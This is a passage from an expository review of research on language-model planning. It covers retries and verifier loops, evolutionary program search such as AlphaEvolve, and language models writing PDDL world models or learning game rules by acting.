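To find out whether one planning ability could explain the results, Huang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The version that fitted best has two abilities. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

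$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2})$$

where θ stands for the model's two abilities, *b* for the question's two difficulties, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the first factor is 0.95 and the second 0.3, the model answers correctly about 29% of the time, and perfecting the first ability would raise this only to 30%.

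The first ability, which corresponds to checking single steps, improved with model size and longer reasoning, but the second, which corresponds to judging what can be reached, barely changed. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the estimated slope against the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for the first ability and 0.07 for the second. The files for recording explored states didn't improve the second ability either.

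The models' scores on judging whether particular actions can ever become possible depended heavily on how the question was asked. They answered 63% of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would get about half, but got about 3% when they had to produce an answer themselves. A benchmark that offers candidate answers can therefore make models look far better at this than they are.

Huang and colleagues next gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable states. Its score rose from 56.9% to 70.0% on questions about whether a state can be reached, but only from 6.9% to 10.0% on questions about reachable actions. The list made no real difference on questions about the conditions that every plan must meet (53.8% without it, 52.3% with it). They conclude that the model can read such a list but cannot produce one, though most of the support for this comes from the questions about reachable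 states.

Asking the model to write a program that lists the states lowered its score on the first type of question to 35.4%, mostly because the program encoded the problem wrongly or listed the states wrongly. The program's list was right on 325 of all 1,040 questions, and the final answer was right on every one of those 325.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The results of Huang and colleagues and of Corrêa and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the models they tested differ greatly in size. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the largest model Huang and colleagues tested, and Corrêa and colleagues found that it performed well below GPT-5 and Gemini. Huang and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, and they acknowledge that larger models may have abilities that smaller ones lack. The flat performance they found between 0.8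 and 27 billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger models.

The tests also measure different abilities. A model can write a plan by finding one route to the goal, but it has to rule out every route to determine that a state is unreachable. Corrêa and colleagues gave credit only for valid plans, so a model could do very well on their test while still being poor at recognizing impossible tasks, especially in domains where a recipe works.

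The direct evidence on impossible tasks comes from older models. Besides the o1 result, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families on fifty tasks, ten of them unsolvable, under various prompts and agent designs. The models recognized an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%) and called a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 runs. The study used models without built-in long reasoning because the prompting methods it tested predate such models.

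### Models released since mid-2026

There is less evidence on the newest models, and most of it concerns puzzles. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) asked seven models for the shortest complete solution to sliding-block puzzles, with no tools or feedback. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on its measures of execution and coordination, over 960 attempts each, but their solutions averaged about 8, 10 and 13 moves longer than necessary, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 98.3% on execution and 85.0% on coordination. These results are consistent with the competition study, in which the models did well when any valid plan was acceptable.

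*MindTopo* (2026) tested models on problems about continuity, enclosure, knots and similar spatial properties. GPT-6 Astra had the highest averages, with 59.5% on questions about these properties and 49.8% on tasks that required planning with them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower, with 19.8% on planning. Spatial puzzles are still difficult for even the best models. On the easy planning tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for humans.

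*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares direct planning with a pipeline that uses a planner, reports a result that goes against the trend. On 600 obfuscated stacking puzzles, Claude 4.6 appears to have scored 60.5% when planning directly, and GPT-5.2 only 6.2%. The older GPT-5 solved 42% of the much larger obfuscated tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, and o1-preview solved about half of its obfuscated stacking puzzles in 2024. GPT-5.2's low score may reflect the settings, such as how much it could reason before answering, more than the model's best performance. Either way, a model's name alone isn't enough for a user to predict how well it will plan.

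### What is left of premise 2

When a problem's rules are fully written out, the best language models now predict many of the effects of their actions without outside help. Premise 2 was that language models do not do this dependably. Some models have produced valid plans of several hundred steps, which is strong evidence that they can keep track of a changing state, at least when they are given the rules. Critics once cited illegal chess moves and failed stacking plans as signs that models could not do this.

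In these tests, the prompt always contained a complete world model, written as a PDDL file, and the language model had to apply it. A truck driver has no such file for the traffic, the weather or a customer who doesn't answer the door. High scores on competition tasks are therefore weak evidence of whether a language model would foresee these things.

Planners still have an advantage in dependability, which Premise 2 also requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks correct. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that VAL rejected, so in effect they ran a generate-and-test loop with a single round. A verifier is useful even with a good proposer, because checking a plan takes very little computation compared with generating one.

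Language models can also do worse when they act step by step than when they write a full plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested both on the same tasks. In the step-by-step version, the agent acted through tools and could check the current state at any time, but one impossible action ended the run. This version should have been no harder, because an agent could always work out a full plan first and then execute it. Yet GPT-4o's best score fell from 77.5% to 40.0% of the solvable tasks. Across all four models, agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions caused 84% of the failures. These models are old, and stronger ones may behave differently. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest placing a sound validator between the agent and its environment, so that an impossible action would return an error the agent could correct. They leave open whether the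 agents would then recover.

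## How much must the language model already know?

When a validator returns an error, the agent can try again, but it still has to come up with a better action. The same holds for any loop in which a language model proposes solutions and a verifier checks them.

How much the model must know therefore depends on how far extra attempts can make up for missing knowledge. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the earlier formula for success within *k* rounds simplifies to

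$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Published results mostly fall well short of this formula, though a few exceed it.

### Retries on problems the model had already failed

The stacking test from the opening section, with its 82% and 10%, comes from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 first had one attempt at every problem in three domains. Valmeekam and colleagues then took 50 problems it had failed in each domain and let it try them again for up to 15 rounds, with the plan checker VAL pointing out errors.

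| Domain | Solved in one attempt | Solved with feedback, out of 50 failed problems | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 (34.3%) | 41 (82%) | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 (14%) | 35 (70%) | 3.3 |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 26 of 600 (4.3%) | 5 (10%) | 7.0 |

With the single-attempt rates, the formula gives 99.8%, 90% and 48% after 15 attempts. GPT-4 fell short of all three.

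The two columns of results are hard to compare directly because they cover different problems. If all the problems in a domain were equally hard and the attempts were independent, failing once wouldn't change the chance of success on the next attempt, and the formula would also apply to the 50 failed problems. In practice, selecting only the failures removes the easiest problems, which by itself lowers the score. Valmeekam and colleagues also set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model would have returned the same plan if given the same prompt again, so the experiment can't show what retries without feedback would have achieved.

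Kambhampati and colleagues repeat the three figures as GPT-4's performance in these domains without mentioning that the test used only problems GPT-4 had already failed. This omission makes the loop look less effective than it was. If the 50 problems were typical of the ones GPT-4 failed, GPT-4 with the loop would have solved about 88% of all the Blocksworld problems, 74% of the Logistics problems and 14% of the obfuscated ones, including those it solved on the first try.

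### Repeated attempts at the same problems

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran a cleaner test in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 the same 100 problems per domain under several conditions. In one, they sent the same prompt repeatedly until an outside checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. In another, each new prompt included all the earlier answers and the first error the checker had found in each. The domains were the two versions of Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.

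The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The second column of figures applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Domain | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured | 25 attempts, measured | 15 rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | over 99 | 68 | 72 | 87 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 93 | 40 | 44 | 37 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 54 | 28 | 42 | 38 |
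| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 4 | 46 | 9 | 14 | 8 |

Repeated attempts fell far short of the formula in every domain, mainly because some problems are harder than others. Suppose GPT-4 had a 40% chance per attempt of solving each of two-fifths of the graphs and no chance on the rest. Its average for one attempt would be 16%, as in the table. Fifteen attempts would solve nearly all of the first group and none of the second, for a total of 40%, which matches the measured score. Further attempts would add nothing, but the measured score rose to 44%, so GPT-4 must have had a small chance on some of the harder graphs.

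For this reason, the formula gives only an upper limit when *p* is an average over many problems. A model that always solves 40% of its problems and never solves the others has the same average as a model with a 40% chance of solving each problem, but retries help only the second model.

The benefit of extra attempts shrinks faster on some tasks than on others. On Blocksworld, the first attempt solved 40 problems, the next 14 attempts added 28, and ten more added only 4. In the Game of 24, the last ten attempts still added 14 problems. Extra attempts keep helping when the model has a small chance of solving many of the remaining problems, but they can't help with a problem for which it never produces the right idea.

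All these gains depend on an outside checker. Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer 15 times and kept the most common answer, which barely improved on a single attempt in any domain (42% on Blocksworld, 14% on colouring, 6% on the Game of 24 and 4% on the obfuscated puzzles). GPT-4 often produced a correct answer among the 15, but voting didn't pick it out. It also rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for the obfuscated puzzles. The language model doesn't have to recognize a correct answer, as long as it generates one and an outside checker can identify it.

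### When feedback adds information

On Blocksworld, feedback solved 87 problems, compared with 68 for repeated attempts. The content of the feedback mattered, since only 60 were solved when the model was told just that its previous answer was wrong. In colouring and obfuscated Blocksworld, feedback was no better than asking again. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, which fits three of their domains better than Blocksworld.

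Asking again with the same prompt also requires the model to read less text. A prompt that carries the whole history gets longer every round, so the total text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. With a fixed prompt, it grows only in proportion to the number of attempts. A user with a fixed budget could therefore run many more plain retries than rounds of feedback.

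The obfuscated puzzles suggest why a precise message can be useless. In one of them, the checker objected that the action "succumb" requires "pain" to be true. This is as exact as a message about blocks, but when the model is told that one block is on top of another, it probably recalls what people do in that situation, whereas the message about pain brings up nothing relevant.

The trip-planning task from the 2024 scheduling study shows both effects. GPT-4o's 40% beat the limit for independent attempts, as described earlier, but GPT-4o-mini reached only 12% against a limit of 47%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 47% against 99%. Gundawar and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so the formula gives a hypothetical comparison, not a condition they tested. Even so, the same kind of messages helped the three models by very different amounts. Attempts in such a loop also depend on one another,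 since a model that makes only small changes to a rejected itinerary may still be close to its first one after all ten rounds.

### Checking steps instead of whole answers

How much the model must already know also depends heavily on how often the verifier checks its work. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently. The chance of a flawless attempt is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. If the verifier checks only the finished answer, the model needs about 194 full attempts on average, or about 9,700 steps. If the verifier checks every step and the model redoes each wrong one immediately, the average falls to 50/0.9, or about 56 steps.

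The second figure is for a verifier that can detect whether a step leads toward the goal. Most step checkers detect only whether a step is legal, and a legal step may still be a mistake, such as stacking A on B too early in the three-block puzzle or pushing a Sokoban box into a corner.

Suppose half of the model's errors are illegal steps, which the verifier catches at once, and half are legal steps that ruin the attempt but go unnoticed until the end. The fraction of accepted steps that are good is then 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, and a run of 50 accepted steps is flawless about 6.7% of the time, so the model needs about 15 attempts. In an intermediate case, the verifier can confirm real progress, but only after every tenth step.

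| What the verifier checks | Average number of steps the model writes |
|---|---|
| The finished answer only | about 9,700 |
| Whether each step is legal, which catches half the errors | about 790 |
| Progress toward the goal, every ten steps | about 143 |
| Progress toward the goal, every step | about 56 |

Checking at five well-placed milestones thus gives most of the benefit of checking every step. But all four figures assume independence, which did not hold in the experiments above. If the model never gets one particular step right, no amount of checking will get it to the goal.

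Checking whether a step leads toward the goal can be as hard as solving the problem, because in general the verifier would have to determine whether a solution still exists after that step. A classical planner can do this in some domains, but then it could also solve the problem by itself. Step checking helps most where progress is easy to measure but the solution is hard to find. For example, a program may pass seven tests instead of six, or a mathematical construction may be slightly larger than the last one.

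### Evolutionary program search

Some of the best-known hybrid systems work on problems of this kind. They use an evolutionary search like the one Lee and colleagues used for travel plans, except that the candidates are programs, which an evaluator scores by running them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, illustrate the idea with a problem about networks. The task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. A search proceeds as follows:

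1. The user supplies a few simple programs that each build such a network.
2. An evaluator runs every program and scores its network by the number of links, with a penalty for triangles and loops of four.
3. The system puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt.
4. The language model writes changed versions of them.
5. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the better ones supply the next prompts.

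The system searches over programs instead of networks partly because many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short code. The language model can also edit a program sensibly, but not a list of several hundred links. Because the evaluator returns a score, a program that is wrong but better than its predecessors still counts as progress.

FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) was the first prominent system of this type. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line. Like the travel-plan search, it evolved several separate populations, periodically emptying the weak ones and refilling them from the survivors.

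In 2025 Google DeepMind followed FunSearch with AlphaEvolve, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, puts much more context into its prompts, needs only thousands of samples and does better with the strongest models. It needs fewer samples partly because the model knows more and partly because the system uses more computing. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each slow call to the model produces a program that is itself a search method, which can quickly test millions of candidates within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds.

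Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but fell short on others. They found that it does well when the score rises smoothly as candidates get better, and sometimes struggles otherwise. The step-checking arithmetic also assumed that partial progress is rewarded. Where it isn't, the search is close to blind retrying.

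#### Tests with a weaker model

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive language model with a cheap one on one of the 67 problems, an autocorrelation inequality whose candidates are quick to score. The cheap model cost about 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. Across 20 experiments with the expensive model and 50 with the cheap one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same quality. Its model fees were still roughly 7 to 15 times lower, though the evaluator's computing time doubles along with the calls. Beating the best published bound with the cheap model cost a few dollars in model fees.

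For Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set contains, for every point of a finite space, a whole line through that point except perhaps the point itself. Georgiev and colleagues add that the ratio of calls tends to grow on harder problems. So on an easy problem with a smooth score, extra attempts can replace knowledge at a modest price, but on a harder problem they may not, however many are made.

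Variety in a proposer's ideas may matter as well as its knowledge. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model helps by proposing different approaches, even if they are worse on average. The earlier results fit this explanation, since a proposer that keeps returning to one wrong idea gains little from retries.

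#### Later systems

Newer systems reportedly need even fewer samples. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch generated two million programs for a single instance of one problem, at a cost of $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing, while ShinkaEvolve, a system from 2025, has needed as few as 150 samples on some tasks. The system that *The Little Scientist* introduces reached a top-ranked result on its benchmark with 2,100 language model calls. These counts come from different problems, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but the choice of problem alone can't explain a drop from millions to hundreds or thousands.

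Some of the drop comes from the harness. ShinkaEvolve chooses more carefully which programs to build on, rejects new ones too similar to old ones, and learns which language model to call. *CodeEvolve* (2025) removed the components of its open-source system one at a time and found that none was sufficient alone. The system still produced strong results for its cost with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

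Some of the knowledge a hybrid system uses comes from its language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that hold as many ones as possible without containing certain forbidden patterns. The paper notes that AlphaEvolve does not train its language model on the problem at hand. Apart from the scores its proposals receive, the model can therefore draw only on its earlier training and the prompt.

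### What the proposer has to supply

The proposer has to supply relevant ideas, useful subgoals and a sense of which check to run.

A language model's plan can help a planner even when the plan is wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans, most of them wrong, to LPG, a planner that starts from a flawed plan and repairs it. On Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. In Logistics the figures, in the same order, were 51.3, 77.5 and 144.4. The repaired plans were somewhat longer than those LPG found from scratch. When Blocksworld was described with misleading names, GPT-4's plans were no better than an empty one (16.1 steps against 15.8). GPT-4 contributed a rough memory of how people stack blocks and deliver parcels, which it could not use when the names gave no hint of it.

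Models can also get ideas from outside sources. In AlphaEvolve, the user may add expert advice to the prompt. DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), researches the literature before it writes code, because its builders doubt that a language model's own ideas are enough when the range of possible methods is unbounded. Both methods still depend on the model to work out how an outside idea applies to the problem.

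Subgoals create the milestones that make checking efficient. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of helping the planner Fast Downward with problems too large for it to solve in three minutes. A program first split each problem into ordered parts. When the planner still ran out of time, the language model DeepSeek-R1 either picked the next action from a list of legal ones or described an intermediate state for the planner to reach.

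| Problems solved | Blocks (50) | Depot, stacking and delivering crates (22) | Transport with limited fuel and random names (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward alone | 26 | 5 | 15 |
| With splitting, no language model | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Model picks actions | 37 | 17 | 15 |
| Model proposes intermediate states | 49 | 19 | 15 |

Splitting the problems brought most of the gain, and the language model's subgoals added 9 solved problems in Blocks and 4 in Depot. Having the model pick single actions did slightly worse in Blocks than using no language model. The problem sets are small, and Yu and colleagues set Fast Downward to look for the shortest plans, which takes longer than finding any plan. They also suspect that some intermediate states undid goals the planner had already reached. Still, the comparison suggests that a language model is more useful for proposing rough subgoals than for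 choosing each action, at least when a planner can fill in the actions.

The model's help added nothing on the transport problems with random names. GPT-5 alone also solved none of these 30, although it solved 42% of Corrêa and colleagues' obfuscated tasks in other domains. Models since GPT-4 may therefore depend less on familiar names, but the evidence is mixed.

In most of these experiments, the model never had to decide what to check, because the researchers had already chosen the verifier and ran it on every candidate. *The Little Scientist* requires more of its agent, which must state why it expects a change to help. The agent then sees the results for each test case separately, so it can find cases that contradict its explanation. An agent that decides when to call tools has an even greater need to recognize what needs checking. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested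 mostly lacked this ability, since they seldom looked up the current state before acting. At the haulage firm, an agent that decides when to call tools would look up a bridge's weight limit only if its own knowledge suggested that the truck might be too heavy.

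## Who builds the model of the world inside the verifier?

Planners, simulators and rule checkers all contain a world model, and in most of the experiments so far, people wrote the world model before the language model was given its first problem. An agent can look up a bridge's weight limit, for example, only if somebody has entered it.

The regress objection is that attaching a verifier only passes the job of building a world model to whoever writes the verifier. If people write it, hybrid systems will work only in fields where someone has already written one, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* notes that this work is costly and usually takes an expert. If the language model writes it, premise 2 applies again, since a system that can't dependably predict an action's effects seems a poor choice for describing them.

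One reply is that the regress stops with people, who need to write each model only once. The haulage firm can use the same map for every delivery. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to older rule-based AI, in which a "knowledge engineer" turned what experts knew into rules. They expect the language model to take over much of the engineer's job, while experts check and refine the result.

Writing rules may be easier than applying them. A dispatcher knows that a truck leaves one city when it drives to another, but she may still lose track of twelve trucks after forty moves. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* that language models are better at describing what each action requires and causes than at putting actions in the right order. If they are right, the language model could write the rules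 and leave the ordering to a planner.

### What there is to write

A PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file defines the actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. An action for driving a truck between connected cities could look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
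  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The parameters are a truck and two cities. The preconditions are that the truck is in the first city and that a road leads to the second. The effects are that the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. Each of these four conditions is easy to forget, and the consequences depend on which one is missing.

| Missing part | What happens in the planner |
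|---|---|
| `(at ?t ?from)` | A truck can leave from a city it isn't in |
| `(road ?from ?to)` | A truck can drive between any two cities |
| `(at ?t ?to)` | No truck ever arrives, so the planner finds no plan |
| `(not (at ?t ?from))` | A truck is in two cities at once and can deliver in both |

Only the third mistake is likely to be noticed, because a description that forbids too much tends to leave the planner without a plan. The other three make the description too permissive, so the planner returns wrong plans that look fine.

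### A certified route over a weak bridge

Suppose the haulage firm uses this action to send a truck from the depot to a school. The direct road crosses a bridge, and a longer route goes through the bakery's town. The loaded truck weighs 18 tonnes, and the bridge can take 12. Whoever wrote the files left out weights.

A planner that looks for the shortest plan returns a single step, `(drive truck1 depot school)`. VAL, the plan checker from earlier sections, accepts the plan because the truck starts at the depot, a road leads from there to the school, and the step leaves the truck at the school, as the goal requires. The driver then reaches the bridge and has to turn round, or doesn't notice the sign and breaks the bridge.

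Both programs are sound by their own model, and neither made an error. A second planner that read the same files would miss the problem too. The fix is to add a precondition such as `(can-bear ?from ?to ?t)` and to list every road that can bear each truck. The planner then sends the truck through the bakery's town. But the new plan could still fail if the list is out of date or based on the truck's empty weight.

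Programs such as VAL can check a plan against a model, but they have no access to the world, so they can't check whether the model matches it. When Kambhampati and colleagues write that a plan which passes VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model", the words "by its model" limit the guarantee to the plan's agreement with the model. Similarly, a proof checker can't detect that somebody translated a theorem wrongly, and a physical simulator can't detect that its value for friction is wrong.

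### How well language models write the rules

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL for 41 actions in three domains, two from planning competitions and one for a household robot. GPT-4 wrote the actions one at a time, reusing the vocabulary it had already introduced. It then went through them all again, because it could easily miss that a cupboard might be shut, for example, until it had described the action of opening one. VAL caught the syntax errors, and people caught factual errors such as missing effects. GPT-4 translated the PDDL into English for those who couldn't read it.

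GPT-4 corrected all the errors once it was told about them, and planners then solved 48 tasks with the corrected files. But people still compared the rules with the world.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models without human help. The models received general descriptions of 101 domains, with the vocabulary supplied, and had to infer the preconditions and effects. The study scored their output against reference files using F1, which falls both when a model omits a condition and when it adds a wrong one. A model that wrote only one of the two preconditions of `drive` would score 67% on that part. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on preconditions and on effects. Most errors omitted essential preconditions or effects, which often makes the resulting domain model too permissive.

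After three rounds of correction using a validator's error messages, the share of GPT-4o-mini's files that a program could read rose from 48.5% to 72.3%. Hu and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the rules were right, but its verdicts barely agreed with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

#### PDDLCoder

Newer systems do much better. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes both PDDL files from a plain description, without the vocabulary that Hu and colleagues supplied. It can call the planner Fast Downward, VAL, and a second language model that checks the resulting plan for steps that make no sense. The second model sees the original description but not the PDDL, so the formal notation can't mislead it. The plan then runs in an environment that the agent never had access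 to.

The test had 106 problems in four domains. With DeepSeek v4 Flash as its language model, PDDLCoder solved 89.6%. The same model solved at most 74.5% when it wrote plans directly, and at most 45.3% with either of two earlier methods of writing PDDL. The table shows the outcomes for four language models, and for DeepSeek without the second model.

| Language model | Unreadable PDDL | No plan found | Plan failed in the environment | Plan worked |
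|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| DeepSeek, no second model | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 31b | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

The fourth column contains the weak bridges, where a sound planner found a plan that didn't work. This happened with 9 of the 104 plans found for DeepSeek and 49 of the 60 found for Qwen. Some of these plans may have been good and failed only because a language model made mistakes translating them into the environment's action names. In a test on correct plans, about 2% failed after that translation. Very few problems ended with no plan, so the planner's failures were a poor guide to whether the rules were right.

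The second model cut DeepSeek's failed plans from 28 to 9. In one domain, a robot moves rings between pegs, and the first drafts often let it take a ring from underneath another. A reader of the plan can notice this error without knowing PDDL. Hu and colleagues' judge was an older model, and it had to find missing conditions in the rules themselves, which may be harder than spotting an absurd step.

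#### Writing only the problem file

Two other 2026 studies supplied the domain file, so the language model had to describe only the particular problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* used 1,000 test problems from 13 domains. Without special training, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, wrote files that the planner could solve 9.7% of the time. Training on examples raised this to 80.1%, and also sending the planner's error messages back to the model for up to five repairs raised it to 80.7%. These rates count only files that a program could read, which was about 85% of them after training. Training made the larger GPT-OSS-20B worse.

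A typical error was a missing fact. In a delivery problem, the model might list the truck, the parcel and the destination but omit a road, so that no truck could move. The planner finds that no plan exists, and the model adds the road. The loop would not catch an invented road, because the repairs stop once the planner finds a plan. It could even encourage invented roads, since adding one is an easy way to make a problem solvable. The study's evaluation guards against this by comparing the plans with reference plans, but a user with a new problem has no reference plan.

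*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that can be described briefly in English but need a very long PDDL file, such as 10,000 blocks of which all the even-numbered ones form one stack. The model writes a Python program that generates the file instead of writing out every fact itself. On 270 problems in four domains, the strongest models kept their accuracy with this method as the problems grew. When DeepSeek wrote the facts out directly, it used up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens on the larger problems in two of the domains.

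Qwen2.5-Coder, a weaker model, made most of its errors in the loops of its programs. In a domain about serving sandwiches, every error that Jiang and colleagues examined put children at the wrong tables. The resulting problem can still be solvable, but it is a different problem from the intended one. They caught these errors by comparing each file with a correct one.

### Heuristics

A language model can get a planner's *heuristic* wrong at little risk. A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a given state is from the goal, and classical planners usually use one to explore the most promising states first. For deliveries, a crude heuristic is the number of parcels that have not yet arrived. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) has language models write heuristics as Python code.

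A bad heuristic can slow the search or make the plan longer than necessary, but it can't make an illegal plan pass, because the planner still takes the preconditions and effects from the domain file. Developers can judge a heuristic by counting how many sample problems the planner solves with it, without knowing whether it is true. The regress objection is therefore weak against model-written heuristics, but they do little to answer it, because somebody still has to write the domain file.

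### Rules learned by acting

In all of these studies, the model got a description of the domain in words. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, describe a system that gets none. It plays the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Every action counts against its score. Tycho's world models are ordinary Python programs, and it builds and uses them like this:

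1. The harness records every frame and every action.
2. The agent, or a separate "builder" model, writes a program that sets up a level from its first frame, applies an action, draws the frame that should follow, and classifies the result as won, lost or unfinished.
3. The harness replays the recorded actions through the program and compares the predicted frames with the observed ones. The program may leave cells blank if it can't predict them.
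4. Where a prediction was wrong, the agent or the builder revises the program.
5. A search routine looks for a sequence of actions that wins the level inside the program.
6. The agent plays the sequence one action at a time, and the harness withdraws the plan if a real frame differs from the predicted one.

In one game, the player moves paint droppers over a canvas to copy a target picture. Before the fifth level, the program had reproduced all 38 recorded changes it was tested on, and it contained a 13-action solution. The agent played those actions and won on the first attempt.

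Lehmann and colleagues tested four versions on the 25 public games (183 levels), using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each level's score depends on the square of the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets 25 points out of 100. The last column shows how often the program correctly predicted the next frame before each move.

| Who writes the program | Score | Levels completed | Predictions that matched |
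|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | none made |
| The playing agent | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% |
| A builder, when the agent asks | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% |
| A builder, whenever a check fails | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% |

With the best of these versions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100 and completed every level. Opus 5 used 61% fewer actions than the human baselines. Each result comes from a single run, five of the games informed the design of the harness, and some or all of the games were public before the models' training data ended. Unpublished games would be a better test.

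The scores also suggest that the executable world model contributed less than Tycho's records, notes and code tools. Opus 4.8 has an official score of 1.5 on the benchmark without Tycho, although the conditions differ. With those tools but no world model it scored about 79, and the best version with one scored about 9 points higher. Still, contrary to the skeptics' view, Opus 4.8 could evidently work out many of the rules for itself.

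#### An accurate program with the wrong goal

The version with by far the most accurate programs came third. Its constant repairs used many model calls, and some games ran out of budget. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* treats a world model's accuracy and its usefulness to the agent as separate things to evaluate, and this result shows that the two can differ.

A program can also be right about how things move and wrong about what counts as winning. In a game with a gripper and blocks, the builder's simulator reproduced the observed moves exactly, but the agent had never finished a level, so it had no evidence about the goal. It guessed several goals from pictures on the screen, found long plans for them in the simulator, and carried them out. After 314 actions it had completed no levels. The version with automatic repairs completed all eight levels of the same game, so the same language model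 could work out the rules.

### What can check the model against the world

Tycho's replay compares a model with the world, which VAL never does. Lehmann and colleagues treat a match as "evidence rather than proof", because the records cover only situations that have come up. The haulage firm can test its model the same way against its delivery logs. If 1% of crossings like the recorded ones failed, there would be only about a 5% chance of 300 successes in a row, so 300 successes are good evidence that such crossings are safe. But if no truck in the logs weighed more than 8 tonnes, models with and without the weight limit would both reproduce every entry.

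Evidence is most useful where two candidate models predict different things. In another of the games, the agent had to use pistons to get coloured pieces into sockets, and its program assumed that pistons always pushed downwards. The program searched all 6,888 states it could reach and found no way to win. The level had to be winnable, so something in the program was wrong. The agent then guessed that a piston pushes away from whatever surface holds it. The first action of the new plan showed which way the pistons pointed, and the twelfth carried a piece upwards as predicted. The agent won in 45 actions, against a human baseline of 132.

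A failed plan is also evidence about which model is right, as in PDDLCoder's held-out environments, but relying on failures is acceptable only when they do little harm. In ARC-AGI-3, restarting a level takes one action, but nobody should drive an 18-tonne vehicle onto the bridge to find out which model is right. The firm has to rely on the sign, the engineer's records or someone who knows the road, and a language model can help only by finding these sources and copying the weight limit correctly.

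## What have proof checkers and running code made possible?

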